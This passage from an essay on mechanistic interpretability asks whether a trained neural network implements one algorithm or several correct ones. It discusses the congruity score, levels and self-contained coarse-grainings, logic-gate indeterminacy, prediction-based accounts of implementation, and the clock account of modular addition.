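Nobody can list all the implementations of an algorithm, so they estimate equivalence with a score called congruity. Sun and Toneva give the intuition in their conference slides: if two networks share an interpretation, suitable perturbations of one can make it look like the other. The procedure goes as follows. Find the components of each network that don't affect its behaviour on the task, and alter them to get a variant that should have the same interpretation. Then check whether the network's internal values are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other network, where "closer" means that a linear map converts one set into the other with less error. Do this in both directions, repeat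 for n rounds, and let s be the number of times the network's own variant was at least as close. The score is

$$1-\left|\frac{s}{n}-1\right|.$$

Ten rounds give twenty comparisons. If the network's own variant wins all twenty, the networks are easy to tell apart and the score is 0. If it wins ten, as expected by chance, the score is 1.

To calibrate the score, Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four begin by sorting the list and differ in what they check afterwards; one of these checks that odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates by counting or comparing. The researchers turned each program into 100 transformers of various sizes, all at least 96% accurate. Congruity averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between the sorting programs and the other two. An intermediate value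 like 0.43 might be expected if the four sorting programs are different algorithms that share the higher-level description "sort, then check". Sun and Toneva suggest that the score could serve as a graded measure of broad differences.

They also tested language models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Average scores were 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two, which agrees with earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

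These results support the idea that networks can share an algorithm at one level and differ at another. They don't bear directly on whether one network can have two algorithms, because congruity compares networks without identifying any algorithm. The level of comparison also depends entirely on which perturbations the researcher uses to make the variants.

### From compatible to nested

The argument from one causal system establishes that true accounts are compatible, but not that they are nested. Two algorithms are compatible if some network implements both. If one is a coarser version of the other, and the mappings compose, every network that implements the finer one also implements the coarser one. The remainder modulo 2 exactly describes counters modulo 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on, and the remainder modulo 3 exactly describes counters modulo 3, 6, 9 and so on. Both describe the counter modulo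 6, so they are compatible, but neither is a coarser version of the other, because only the first describes the counter modulo 4 and only the second describes the counter modulo 9.

Overlaps like this are easy to construct. For any two circuits that give the same outputs on a task, Sun and Toneva describe a network that runs both side by side and averages their results. Because the results are equal, averaging them doesn't change the output. Both circuits are abstractions of that network under Sun and Toneva's definition. A sorting program and a counting program could therefore both correctly describe a third network, even though the congruity between their own networks is about 0.01. However, changing one half's result moves the final average only half as far, so each circuit describes its half of the network and not the final output.

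This catch suggests that the best reply for a defender of one algorithm is to call the incomparable accounts fragments of it. Neither remainder alone determines what the six-state counter will show next, but the two together do, and the pair is the algorithm. Likewise, the side-by-side network has one algorithm, "sort, count and average". If an account has to explain the network's whole output, the fragments are no longer rival accounts.

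The reply handles many cases, but some incomparable accounts explain the whole output. Circuit M correctly describes the hand-built same-or-different network, with variable B1 for the first comparison and B2 for the second. It can be shortened by omitting B2 and computing the answer from B1 and the last two inputs, or by omitting B1 and computing it from B2 and the first two inputs. Each shortened circuit gives the right answer on all 16 inputs and correctly predicts every intervention on the variables it keeps. Neither is a coarser version of the other, because each keeps a variable whose changes have no counterpart in the other.

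Still, both shortened circuits follow from M, which is short enough to understand. The position is therefore easiest to defend if its holders stop claiming that all correct accounts form a single series of levels. They could claim instead that any two correct accounts of a network follow from a third that a person can still grasp. Every correct account follows from the full list of weights, but no one can grasp that list. We know that M is such a third account for the hand-built network only because someone designed the network that way. For a trained network, researchers have to find one.

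## The case for many correct descriptions that do not nest

Pluralists about neural networks doubt that every pair of correct descriptions must have a third, understandable one underlying it. They think correct descriptions normally don't nest, and that a single series of levels is an exception that needs a special reason. Philosophers have argued for this view about science in general, and complex systems researchers have formulated it mathematically.

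### Levels that don't form a ladder

*Levels* (List, 2019) gives a general definition of a system of levels that doesn't require the levels to form a ladder. People often picture the sciences as a ladder, and in 1958 Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam listed its rungs as elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, multicellular living things and social groups.

List defines a system as a set of levels with mappings from lower levels to higher ones. A mapping from L to L′ means that L′ supervenes on L, so nothing can change at L′ unless something changes at L. The mappings must chain together, so if chemistry supervenes on physics and biology on chemistry, then biology supervenes on physics. Every level must supervene on itself, and there can be at most one mapping from any level to any other.

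These conditions allow two levels with no mapping between them in either direction. List calls a system linear if, for any two different levels, exactly one supervenes on the other, and treats this as a special case. Biological and geological facts presumably both supervene on physical facts, but a region's biology doesn't determine its geology, or the reverse. In the simplest systems List considers, each level groups the same set of states in its own way, and one level supervenes on another if and only if dropping distinctions from the second gives the first.

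In *Extending List's Levels*, Dewar, Fletcher and Hudetz (2019) propose allowing more than one mapping between two levels. In their example from political science, one can score how much a voter likes each candidate or record only which candidates the voter approves of. The scores determine the approvals once someone picks a threshold, but several thresholds may work equally well. Suppose the possible scores are 3, 6 and 8. A threshold of 5 groups 6 with 8, and a threshold of 7 groups 6 with 3, so neither record of approvals determines the other. Marr's step from realisations to algorithms also leaves the choice of mapping open.

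Wimsatt's *The Ontology of Complex Systems* (1994) describes biology in similar terms. He calls a set of variables a "perspective" if it is enough for its own class of problems but leaves out much of the system. Anatomy, physiology and genetics are each perspectives on an organism. Levels are the special case in which each part in one perspective fits entirely inside a part in another.

This makes non-nested descriptions easy to find, perhaps too easy. List's definition counts any grouping of states as a level, including "below 3 or not" for the six-state counter, even though knowing whether the counter is below 3 isn't enough to predict whether it will be below 3 at the next step. The case for pluralism about algorithms needs descriptions in which the current state is enough to predict the next one.

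### Descriptions that predict their own future

Rosas and colleagues give a stricter requirement, which they explain by comparing it to software. When a computer runs c = a + b, the value of c depends on the values of a and b, whatever the electrons in the transistors are doing. They ask when a natural system has a coarse description that is independent of the details in the same way.

Let X be the full state of a system over time and Z a coarse description of it. Z is self-contained if someone who has watched only Z can predict its future as well as someone who has watched all of X:

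$$I(\text{past of }Z;\,\text{future of }Z)=I(\text{past of }X;\,\text{future of }Z).$$

Here I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing tells us about another.

To make these predictions, an observer has to remember only which class the past belongs to. Two pasts belong to the same class if they give every possible future the same probability. These classes are the states of the epsilon-machine, the smallest machine that predicts as well as one could from the entire past. A series of fair coin tosses needs only one state, because no past changes the odds.

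A description can fail the one-step condition for exactness and still be self-contained for an observer with a memory. In one of Rosas and colleagues' examples, a system cycles through four states, a, b, c and d, while an observer sees only A (for a or b) or B (for c or d). The observer therefore sees A, A, B, B, repeating. A single A doesn't determine what comes next, but the last two observations do. B follows AA, for example, and A follows BA. But the description's epsilon-machine has four states, as many as the full cycle, so the observer's memory has to restore every distinction that the description dropped.

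Rosas and colleagues then sort the pasts of the full system X by the futures of Z, which gives a second machine that captures which differences in X affect Z later. If its states match those of Z's own epsilon-machine, every such difference is visible in Z. They prove that the states match if and only if Z is self-contained. They also say that the machines support claims about interventions only if X leaves out nothing relevant. This is a serious limitation in biology, but much less so for an artificial network, because researchers can read all of its internal values.

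The condition is easier to check for a Markov process, in which the present state alone determines the probabilities of the next one. Suppose such a process has three states, a, b and c, and we merge a with b. The merged description works if the chance of moving to c is the same from a as from b. If it is 0.2 from a and 0.6 from b, an observer who knows only that the state is "a or b" can't determine the chance of moving to c. In general, all states in a group must have the same chance of moving into each group. Mathematicians call such a grouping strongly lumpable, and it is the counterpart of an exact description for noisy processes.

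A grouping can seem adequate and still fail this test. In another of their examples, a process has four states, and an observer sees only whether it is in group A (states 1 and 2) or group B (states 3 and 4). The process always moves into A from 1 or 3 and into B from 2 or 4, and it picks at random between the two states of the group it enters. If all four states are equally likely at the start, the sequence of groups looks like a series of coin tosses, and a one-state machine predicts it as well as anyone can from the groups alone. But the full state determines the next group. A description that seems complete on ordinary data may therefore miss something that an intervention would reveal.

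### A small memory network

One of the systems that Rosas and colleagues analyse is a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory in which each neuron is on (+1) or off (−1). A formula sets the connections so that the network stores chosen patterns. With n neurons and patterns p¹, p² and so on, the weight between neurons i and j is

$$w_{ij}=\frac1n\sum_\mu p^\mu_i\,p^\mu_j .$$

At each step, neuron j receives the input $h_j=\sum_i w_{ij}X_i$ and is on at the next step with a probability that rises with $h_j$.

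The coarse description records how closely the present state resembles each stored pattern. The overlap with pattern μ is

$$Z^\mu=\frac1n\sum_i p^\mu_i X_i ,$$

which is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for the exact opposite. Substituting the weights into the input gives

$$h_j=\sum_\mu p^\mu_j Z^\mu .$$

The neurons' present values now appear only through the overlaps, so the present overlaps determine the probability of every next state. They therefore also determine the probability of every next set of overlaps, which makes the overlaps self-contained.

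Take four neurons that store the patterns (+, +, +, +) and (+, +, −, −):

| State | Overlap with first pattern | Overlap with second pattern | Inputs to the four neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| +, +, +, − | ½ | ½ | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| +, +, −, + | ½ | ½ | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| +, −, +, + | ½ | −½ | 0, 0, 1, 1 |

The first two states differ, but they have the same overlaps and so the same future. The network has sixteen states but only nine combinations of overlaps.

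This tiny network also has self-contained descriptions that don't nest. The two patterns happen to cancel every connection between the first pair of neurons and the second, so the sum X₁ + X₂ predicts its own future, and so does X₃ + X₄. Neither sum determines the other, and both can be calculated from the overlaps. Most choices of patterns leave some connections between the two pairs. Rosas and colleagues identify only the overlaps as a self-contained level.

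### Why self-contained descriptions form a lattice

Another case study by Rosas and colleagues contains a less contrived pair of descriptions that do not nest. A gas of n molecules occupies two connected chambers. At each step the model picks one molecule at random and, with probability q, moves it to the other chamber. Rosas and colleagues show that the number of molecules in the first chamber is self-contained. When it is z, it falls by one with probability qz/n and rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n. The location of any one molecule is also self-contained, though they don't mention this, because it changes with probability q/n whatever the others do. In a gas of 40 molecules, neither the number in the first chamber nor the location of molecule 7 determines the other.

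They conclude that the self-contained descriptions of a system form a lattice. We can see why for strongly lumpable groupings of a finite set of states. If we take two such groupings and keep merging groups that share a state until no two overlap, the merged grouping is also strongly lumpable. Each merged group consists of whole original groups, so any two states in the same original group have the same chance of moving into it. Overlapping original groups share a state, so that chance is the same for all the states that end up merged together. The merged grouping is the most detailed description that follows from each of the original two alone.

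Listing both values gives a common refinement for the count and the location of molecule 7, and for any deterministic system, but it can fail when there is noise. Suppose two lamps each switch with probability 0.1 at every tick. A hidden coin, flipped afresh before each tick, decides whether the lamps can only switch together at that tick or can't both switch. The coin doesn't change either lamp's own chance of switching, so each lamp is self-contained, but the pair isn't, because the coin helps to predict whether both will switch.

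Rosas and colleagues say that the self-contained descriptions form a sublattice of all groupings. This claim is too strong for noisy systems, because it implies that listing the values of two self-contained descriptions together always gives a self-contained description. The descriptions still form a lattice. The full state is one self-contained description that determines both lamps. Merging all the self-contained descriptions that determine both lamps gives the least detailed one, which here consists of both lamps and the coin.

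A lattice of descriptions may still turn out to be a single nested chain. The only case study in which Rosas and colleagues work out several levels is a walker on a network of communities, which they describe by its node, by its community and by the size of its community. The node determines the community, which determines the size, so these three descriptions nest.

### Against the One True Decomposition

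Williams and colleagues argue from scientific practice that researchers shouldn't expect a network to have one correct division into parts. Part of their case concerns feature splitting, in which a sparse autoencoder finds more or fewer features depending on settings that the experimenter chose. Researchers have no principled way to pick among the results, and usually treat this as a failure to find the true features. Williams and colleagues reply that it is a failure only if a single true set exists. (The stability that Peng and colleagues found across dictionary sizes takes some of the force out of this example.)

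Williams and colleagues take their other reason from the life sciences, where mechanisms contain other mechanisms. An account of a brain circuit treats a neuron's firing as a simple event, and an account of ion channels explains that firing. Neither is more properly called the mechanism, and biologists choose between them according to what they want to know. But these descriptions nest, which someone who believes a network implements one algorithm can accept. Only the remark that science often needs "multiple, cross-cutting models" bears on descriptions that don't nest, and they give no example of two such models for one network.

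### Are the extra descriptions gerrymandered?

A critic can answer that one can always produce more descriptions by choosing boundaries to fit them. Such descriptions might pass a formal test without explaining anything about how the system works.

Rosas and colleagues partly agree. If one component of a system is pure noise, it counts as self-contained, because nothing else in the system predicts it. If a system runs the same process twice, each copy counts as a separate level. They therefore compare the epsilon-machines of the descriptions rather than the descriptions themselves. Noise has a one-state machine, as does a description that treats all states alike, and the two copies have the same machine. This removes several kinds of trivial or duplicate descriptions, but the gas model's two descriptions remain distinct, because with 40 molecules the machine for the count has 41 states and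 the machine for the location of molecule 7 has two.

Philosophers of science offer further filters. Wimsatt proposes treating as real whatever scientists can detect in several independent ways. Biologists once took the mesosome for a part of the bacterial cell, for instance, but its size and number varied with how they prepared the sample, and most now regard it as a by-product of the preparation. Sticker (2026), in *Projection and Invariance in Scientific Explanation*, sets three tests for a real regularity: it survives changes of description that nobody chose with it in mind, it appears in models built on different principles, and it supports predictions about interventions outside the original evidence. For a network, this could mean fitting a mapping on some kinds of interchange intervention, testing it on other kinds, and checking whether an unrelated method finds the same variables.

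Wimsatt also warns that methods can seem independent when they aren't. Designers of newer IQ tests kept questions whose results agreed with older tests, so this agreement was poor evidence that the tests measured anything. Similarly, two interpretability methods could give matching results because both start from the same proposed algorithm.

The objection succeeds against particular descriptions, and pluralists should want such filters. But nothing about these filters suggests that only one description, or one nested series, will pass. Sticker expects several to pass in most sciences.

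### Does a common bottom single out one account?

Every lattice of this kind has a most detailed member from which all the others follow. Someone who thinks the network implements only one algorithm can say that this member is the algorithm and that the others are partial views of it.

In Rosas and colleagues' lattice of machines, the most detailed member is the epsilon-machine of the full system, which drops every distinction that has no effect on the future. It can therefore be much simpler than the full list of neurons. A Hopfield network with 100 neurons has more than 10³⁰ states, but if it stores three patterns, its epsilon-machine has at most about a million, each described by the network's overlaps with the three patterns. This description is short and informative, and "the network compares its state with three memories" is a reasonable candidate for the network's algorithm.

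List answers that whether a system of levels has a lowest level is independent of whether its levels form a single chain. Biology and geology can both rest on physics without either resting on the other. List also thought that one could always construct a common lowest level, even for a system without one. Dewar and colleagues show that this fails for two levels that supervene only on themselves, but their correction doesn't help the pluralist here, because a single network always has its full state as a lowest level. List's answer defends the claim that descriptions needn't nest, but one can still reserve the word "algorithm" for the description at the lowest level.

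A better reply is that the bottom fixes which states to distinguish but not which variables to use. The nine states of the four-neuron network's machine can be written as two overlaps or as the two sums X₁ + X₂ and X₃ + X₄. If the overlaps are ½ and ½, the sums are 2 and 0. Changing only the second overlap, to −½, changes both sums, to 0 and 2. Two researchers could therefore agree on all nine states and still disagree about what the network's parts are. Many researchers would call these two accounts the same because the recoding between them is linear. That is harder to defend for other recodings, such as the one between circuits M and M\*.

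The bottom also needn't be short. For the six-state counter, it is the whole counter.

Choosing instead the description that scores best on some measure, such as how much it predicts per bit of memory, may still leave more than one. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* points out that the best description changes with the measure and with the constraints on which descriptions may compete. Even with both fixed, several descriptions may tie.

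### From these systems to trained networks

None of these works shows a trained network whose inner steps have two correct, incomparable descriptions. The Hopfield network comes closest, but its weights come from a formula, not from training, and its two incomparable sums depend on a convenient choice of patterns.

The mathematics doesn't transfer directly either. Rosas and colleagues assume a process that has separate, countable states and statistics that stay the same over time. Most of the networks in dispute take an input, pass it once through layers with different weights, and stop. Their internal values are also close to continuous, so two inputs rarely produce exactly the same state. Even where the theory applies, epsilon-machines are difficult to estimate from the data of large systems, as Rosas and colleagues note.

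The pluralist's claim is certainly true of the input-output behaviour of some trained networks. If a network adds modulo 6 without error, then "it adds modulo 2" and "it adds modulo 3" are both correct descriptions, and neither nests in the other, however the network computes its answers. These descriptions don't cover the network's intermediate steps, and addition modulo a prime such as 59 can't be split up this way.

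## The case for judging an algorithm by what it explains and predicts

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a network implements many algorithms but think that few of them are worth knowing. They deliberately define implementation in a way that is easy to satisfy, and they choose among algorithms by how well each explains the network's behaviour. Philosophers had earlier faced the same problem in a debate about what ordinary electronic devices compute.

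### One device, two logic gates

A logic gate takes signals that stand for true or false and outputs another such signal. An AND gate outputs "true" only if both its inputs are true, and an OR gate outputs "true" if at least one input is true.

Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, describe a gate in which every voltage is either low (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or high (1.0 to 1.5 volts). The output is high only when both inputs are high. If high voltages stand for "true", this is an AND gate. If low voltages stand for "true", it is an OR gate, because the output is low whenever at least one input is low. Nothing about the voltages favours either labelling. Some functions are the same under both labellings, such as NOT, which reverses a single input. But of the roughly 4.3 billion functions of five true-or-false inputs, only 65,536 are.

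Shagrir, in *Content, Computation and Externalism* (2001), gets AND and OR from one device without swapping any labels. The device is a gate with voltages from 0 to 10, where low is under 2.5, middle is between 2.5 and 5, and high is above 5. Two low inputs give a low output, two high inputs give a high output, and every other combination gives a middle one. To read the device as a logic gate, someone has to choose the voltage at which 0 ends and 1 begins.

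| Inputs | Output | 1 means above 5 volts | 1 means above 2.5 volts |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

This is an AND gate with the boundary at 5 volts and an OR gate with it at 2.5 volts. Shagrir pairs it with a second gate. With the boundary at 5 volts, the second gate outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, and the two gates together add two binary digits, so that 1 and 1 give 10, which is binary for two. With the boundary at 2.5 volts, both are OR gates and the device outputs the same digit twice.

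Swapping labels keeps every distinction between voltages, so it only recodes the same description. Moving the boundary changes which voltages are grouped together, which can produce descriptions that do not nest. The AND and OR descriptions are both exact, but neither follows from the other, because middle voltages count as 0 in the AND description and as 1 in the OR description. Their common refinement is the gate with three levels.

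Someone who thinks that every system has one algorithm can say that the device really implements the three-level gate. Shagrir replies that this doesn't matter. If two people each use a device to add, and only one of the devices could also serve as a pair of OR gates, we would still call the devices computationally equivalent as adders. For Shagrir, only the structure behind the task counts, and what the device represents in that task determines which structure that is. This seems right for devices with a known job, but it helps less with a part of a network whose job nobody knows.

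### Which ambiguities carry over to networks

In *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir distinguish ambiguity in the choice of labels, which they call interpretative indeterminacy, from ambiguity in the choice of groups, which they call functional indeterminacy.

Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, contrast machines whose designers decide in advance how to read the physical states with systems such as brains, where a scientist has to infer or impose a reading. A trained network combines the two. For the most part, engineers decide what the inputs and outputs stand for, such as which input stands for which word and which output stands for "yes", but nobody decides what the numbers in between stand for.

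Relabelling those intermediate values doesn't produce a different algorithm in any interesting sense. In the same-or-different task, the variable for the first comparison could be 0 for "equal" instead of 1, with the later rules adjusted to match. A less obvious relabelling is replacing each number n with 2ⁿ, which turns adding 3 and 5 to get 8 into multiplying 2³ by 2⁵ to get 2⁸. So describing a layer as adding and describing it as multiplying may be two ways of writing the same account.

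Grouping is a more serious problem, because a network's internal numbers are close to continuous and a researcher has to choose every boundary. Looking at the steps inside a system doesn't remove the ambiguity. Papayannopoulos and colleagues point out that different input-output functions always require different algorithms, and that several algorithms can compute the same function. With networks, a researcher also has to decide which recodings to permit before grouping, a question the voltage examples leave out.

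Examining what surrounds one part of a system can sometimes settle which computation that part performs. Fresco and colleagues discuss a neuron that helps locusts escape from approaching objects. Part of the neuron sums two signals, one related to the object's angular size and one to its angular speed. Considered alone, this part could be adding the two quantities or, if the signals are logarithms, multiplying them. Physiologists found that adding size and speed couldn't account for the neuron's firing. Roughly, branches before the summing part compress the signals logarithmically, and a part after it reverses the compression, so the neuron as a whole multiplies. Fresco and colleagues call this sort of investigation an extra explanatory step, and researchers can take the same step in a neural network by checking what earlier layers supply to a variable and how later layers use it.

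### From control to generalisation

Geiger, Harding and Icard start from a theory, held by many philosophers of science, that explaining something means knowing what would change it. An algorithm that a network implements under a contorted mapping does very well by this standard. For every question of the form "what if this variable had another value?", some operation on the network produces the answer. The operations are also modular, so a researcher can set one variable and leave the others as they were. This holds even for circuit M\*, where setting a variable of M requires an awkward double change.

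They therefore see no good reason to deny that such cases are implementation, even though almost any network that solves a task would implement any algorithm for it if there were no limit on mappings. But a claim of implementation can be true without explaining much. If we cared only about one fixed list of inputs and outputs, for one network at one moment, they think control would be almost all we could ask for. In practice we want to know what the network will do on untried inputs, and perhaps after further training. Many tasks, such as summarising a text, also have no complete definition, so no list of tests covers them.

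Their example is a child who solves the same-or-different task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. Suppose we explain this as the child comparing each pair and then comparing the results. If the child can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we should expect the child to succeed when arrows replace the faces. The child only has to judge whether the arrows match, and the rest of the algorithm works as before. If the child fails, we should conclude that the variable for the second pair stood for "same expression" rather than "same".

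The mapping matters here because the network has to process new inputs by the same algorithm without the researcher's help. If a researcher has fitted an elaborate mapping to one set of inputs, there is little reason to expect it to match new inputs to the right states of the algorithm. It is more likely to do so if it picks out something that the network's later steps use. Geiger, Harding and Icard think this partly justifies the common restriction to linear mappings, though they expect the best restriction to vary with the system and the task.

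On this view, the most accurate algorithm isn't always the best explanation. A network might treat one pair of unequal objects as equal and so get some answers wrong. An algorithm that includes this exception would fit the network perfectly, while the plain two-equalities algorithm wouldn't. The plain algorithm may still be more useful, because it is simpler and may predict new cases better. It also lets us describe the wrong answers as errors, which we can't do if the exception is part of the algorithm.

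In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) are also interested in generalisation, but they conclude that each network has a single "ur-explanation", an ideal account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. They consider a proposed explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's at each layer. By that measure, leaving out the exception would make an explanation worse. The two views therefore differ on what a good explanation is for, as well as on how many explanations a network has.

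### Predicting when a language model will be right

The main evidence that Geiger, Harding and Icard cite comes from *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025), which Icard also co-wrote. Huang and colleagues asked whether a language model's internal state can be used to predict if it will answer an unfamiliar kind of prompt correctly.

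They studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks. In one, called PriceTag, the prompt asks whether an item's price lies between two amounts. For each task they took a high-level algorithm from earlier work and used ordinary prompts to find the parts of the network's state that matched its variables, with the same kind of search over rotations as in the same-or-different experiment. Then they changed something that should make no difference. In PriceTag, for example, replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign lowered the model's accuracy from 96% to 91%.

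Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, uses interchange interventions to predict whether the model will answer a prompt correctly. In the earlier sentence about John and Mary, the right continuation is "Mary". The algorithm has a variable for whether the answer is the first or the second name, and here it is the second. The researchers copy the part of the network's state that matches this variable into runs on other prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. If the output in those runs changes to the second name in each prompt, the model has probably computed the variable properly for the original sentence, and the method predicts a correct answer.

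Each test set contained as many correct answers as wrong ones. The score is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. One rival method used the model's confidence in its answer. Another was a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell correct from wrong answers by the network's state at the end of the prompt. On PriceTag they compared as follows:

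| Method | Prompts in dollars | Prompts in lira |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Probe at the end of the prompt | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The probe was best on familiar prompts but lost most of its advantage over guessing when the currency changed, while counterfactual simulation lost little. Across ten altered versions of the five tasks, counterfactual simulation had the highest score on eight and improved on earlier methods by 13.84% on average. It did less well where researchers knew little about the algorithm. On unaltered exam questions, which share little beyond their multiple-choice format, the model's confidence scored slightly higher, at 0.81 against 0.79.

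Huang and colleagues also compared these scores with interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA). Parts of the network with higher IIA generally predicted correctness better, but the relationship disappeared as IIA approached 1. Some parts in early layers had high IIA but predicted poorly on altered prompts, probably because the model computes those values easily whether or not its final answer is right. Huang and colleagues suggest preferring the better predictor when two parts have similar IIA. This is close to what Geiger, Harding and Icard recommend, since it uses prediction to choose between mappings that the usual test can't separate.

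The experiment is good evidence that causal variables help with prediction, at least for algorithms that researchers already understand well. It is weaker evidence that researchers can use prediction to choose between algorithms, because Huang and colleagues never compared two rival algorithms for the same network. They used one algorithm per task and compared different ways of reading the network's state.

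### The claim written out in full

If implementation depends on so much, "network N implements algorithm A" is an incomplete sentence. A fuller version would be: *on these inputs and under these interventions, algorithm A predicts what network N does with this accuracy, given a mapping from this class, and that is good enough for this purpose.*

We can rewrite the claim that the trained same-or-different network implements the two-equalities algorithm in this way:

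| Part of the claim | What goes there |
|---|---|
| Mapping class | Rotations of the first layer, followed by grouping |
| Inputs | Two pairs of objects, as in the task |
| Interventions | Interchange interventions on the variables for the two comparisons |
| Accuracy | IIA of 1.00 in the best setting |
| Purpose | To find out whether the network learned the algorithm that psychologists have proposed for people |

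Changing one line can change the conclusion. Without the rotation, for instance, the best accuracy falls to 0.60 and the claim is no longer plausible. If the purpose is to predict how the network will treat a new sort of object, researchers need a test like the one with lira, because an accuracy of 1.00 on the old sort isn't enough. Two researchers who seem to disagree about a network's algorithm may just have filled in different lines.

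Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend something similar for interpretability claims in general. They want researchers to state which quantity they are estimating, which interventions they mean, and which hypotheses their evidence can't tell apart. They compare such hypotheses to two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. It would be sensible to add a line to the table for hypotheses the evidence can't tell apart. For example, the interventions on the same-or-different network ruled out the first-object algorithm, but they can't rule out one that makes the same predictions about both comparisons and differs elsewhere.

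### Does the purpose make it subjective?

A researcher's purpose affects which question they ask and how good an answer has to be, but most of a fully specified claim about which algorithm a network implements doesn't depend on that purpose. Egan, in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, says of an AND/OR gate that once we specify how it behaves at different voltages, nothing about its computation is left indeterminate. The same is true of a network once we specify the mapping, inputs and interventions, and an experiment can then determine whether the accuracy is 1.00 or 0.60.

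Some philosophers think that purposes can belong to the system itself. In *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, Fresco, Artiga and Wolf appeal to a system's wider function, where necessary, to settle what it computes. The locust's neuron helped locusts avoid collisions long before anyone studied it. A network that engineers trained only to compare prices may also have a function of its own. This idea is harder to apply to a general language model, because training it to predict all kinds of text doesn't single out one way of comparing prices as its function.

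Two researchers with the same purpose could still disagree about whether a simple algorithm with a few errors explains more than a complicated one with none. The best way to settle this is probably to test both on new inputs, but researchers may have to choose before they have the results.

### Rivals that predict equally well

The objection about equal predictions is more difficult. Classical mechanics has two standard formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which make the same predictions about ordinary systems. For a weight of mass m on a spring of stiffness k, the Lagrangian formulation uses position x and velocity v, while the Hamiltonian one uses position and momentum p:

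$$L=\tfrac12mv^2-\tfrac12kx^2,\qquad H=\frac{p^2}{2m}+\tfrac12kx^2.$$

L implies that the velocity changes at the rate −kx/m, and H implies that the position changes at the rate p/m and the momentum at the rate −kx. Since p = mv, these equations describe the same motion, so no measurement of the weight's path could be evidence for one formulation over the other.

The two descriptions of the weight's state are still comparable. The equation p = mv turns each into the other, so they are the same under recoding. Like the traveller's two records, they differ in what stays fixed when something else changes. If the mass doubles, either the velocity stays fixed and the momentum doubles, or the momentum stays fixed and the velocity halves. A physicist has to say which is meant before predicting what will happen. After that, the choice of formulation is mostly a matter of convenience. Researchers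 can treat two accounts of a network the same way if a permitted recoding connects them.

Two accounts can also tie when no permitted recoding turns one into the other. One shortened version of the same-or-different circuit has only the first comparison, and another has only the second. They tie if the purpose is to predict answers to familiar questions, but not necessarily for other purposes. Suppose engineers extend a similar network to accept arrows in the second pair, and it starts making mistakes. The version with a variable for the second comparison can help them locate the fault there, and the other version can't. If the arrows were in the first pair, only the version with the first comparison could help.

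The full circuit is useful in both situations, so a researcher who expects to meet both has a practical reason to prefer it, but this doesn't show that it is the more correct account. If two accounts remain tied on new inputs, under new interventions and after further training, then on Geiger, Harding and Icard's position there is no reason to choose between them, and the network implements both.

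## Clock and pizza, two accounts of networks that add modulo a prime

Two correct accounts of a network that adds modulo a prime can differ only in the steps between input and output. Researchers first explained such networks with the clock, and later some of them with the pizza. Later work revised both accounts, but the older picture is still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, says that analysis of these networks recovers "the learned algorithm", meaning the clock's trigonometry.

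### Adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised those pairs, and started to get the other pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the training set. The researchers then worked out from its weights how it was adding.

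These networks store a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each possible input, and the embeddings place the inputs on circles. On a circle with frequency k, the number a is at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/n, so its position is (cos wa, sin wa). *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies of modular addition that found circles like this.

The clock adds the two angles. Since the network has only the sines and cosines, it has to multiply them:

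$$\cos w(a+b)=\cos wa\cos wb-\sin wa\sin wb,$$
$$\sin w(a+b)=\sin wa\cos wb+\cos wa\sin wb.$$

The network then gives every candidate answer c a score, and the highest score wins. The score at one frequency is

$$\cos w(a+b-c)=\cos w(a+b)\cos wc+\sin w(a+b)\sin wc,$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The last layer can compute this easily, because cos wc and sin wc are fixed weights for each c. It also adds up the scores from all the frequencies.

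Multiplying is the difficult part, because an ordinary layer only takes weighted sums. Attention can do it. Each attention head takes a weighted average of what it reads from a and what it reads from b, and the weights themselves depend on a and b. In two of the four heads, Nanda and colleagues found that the weight on a was close to ½ + α(cos wa − cos wb), plus a similar sine term. If E_a and E_b are the two points on the circle, and we ignore the sine term, such a head outputs

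$$\tfrac12(E_a+E_b)+\alpha(\cos wa-\cos wb)(E_a-E_b).$$

Multiplying out the second coordinate gives −α sin w(a+b), along with terms that involve a or b separately. So the head produces the product that the clock needs, as well as the plain average of the two points, which the clock does not use.

### How strong the evidence for the clock was

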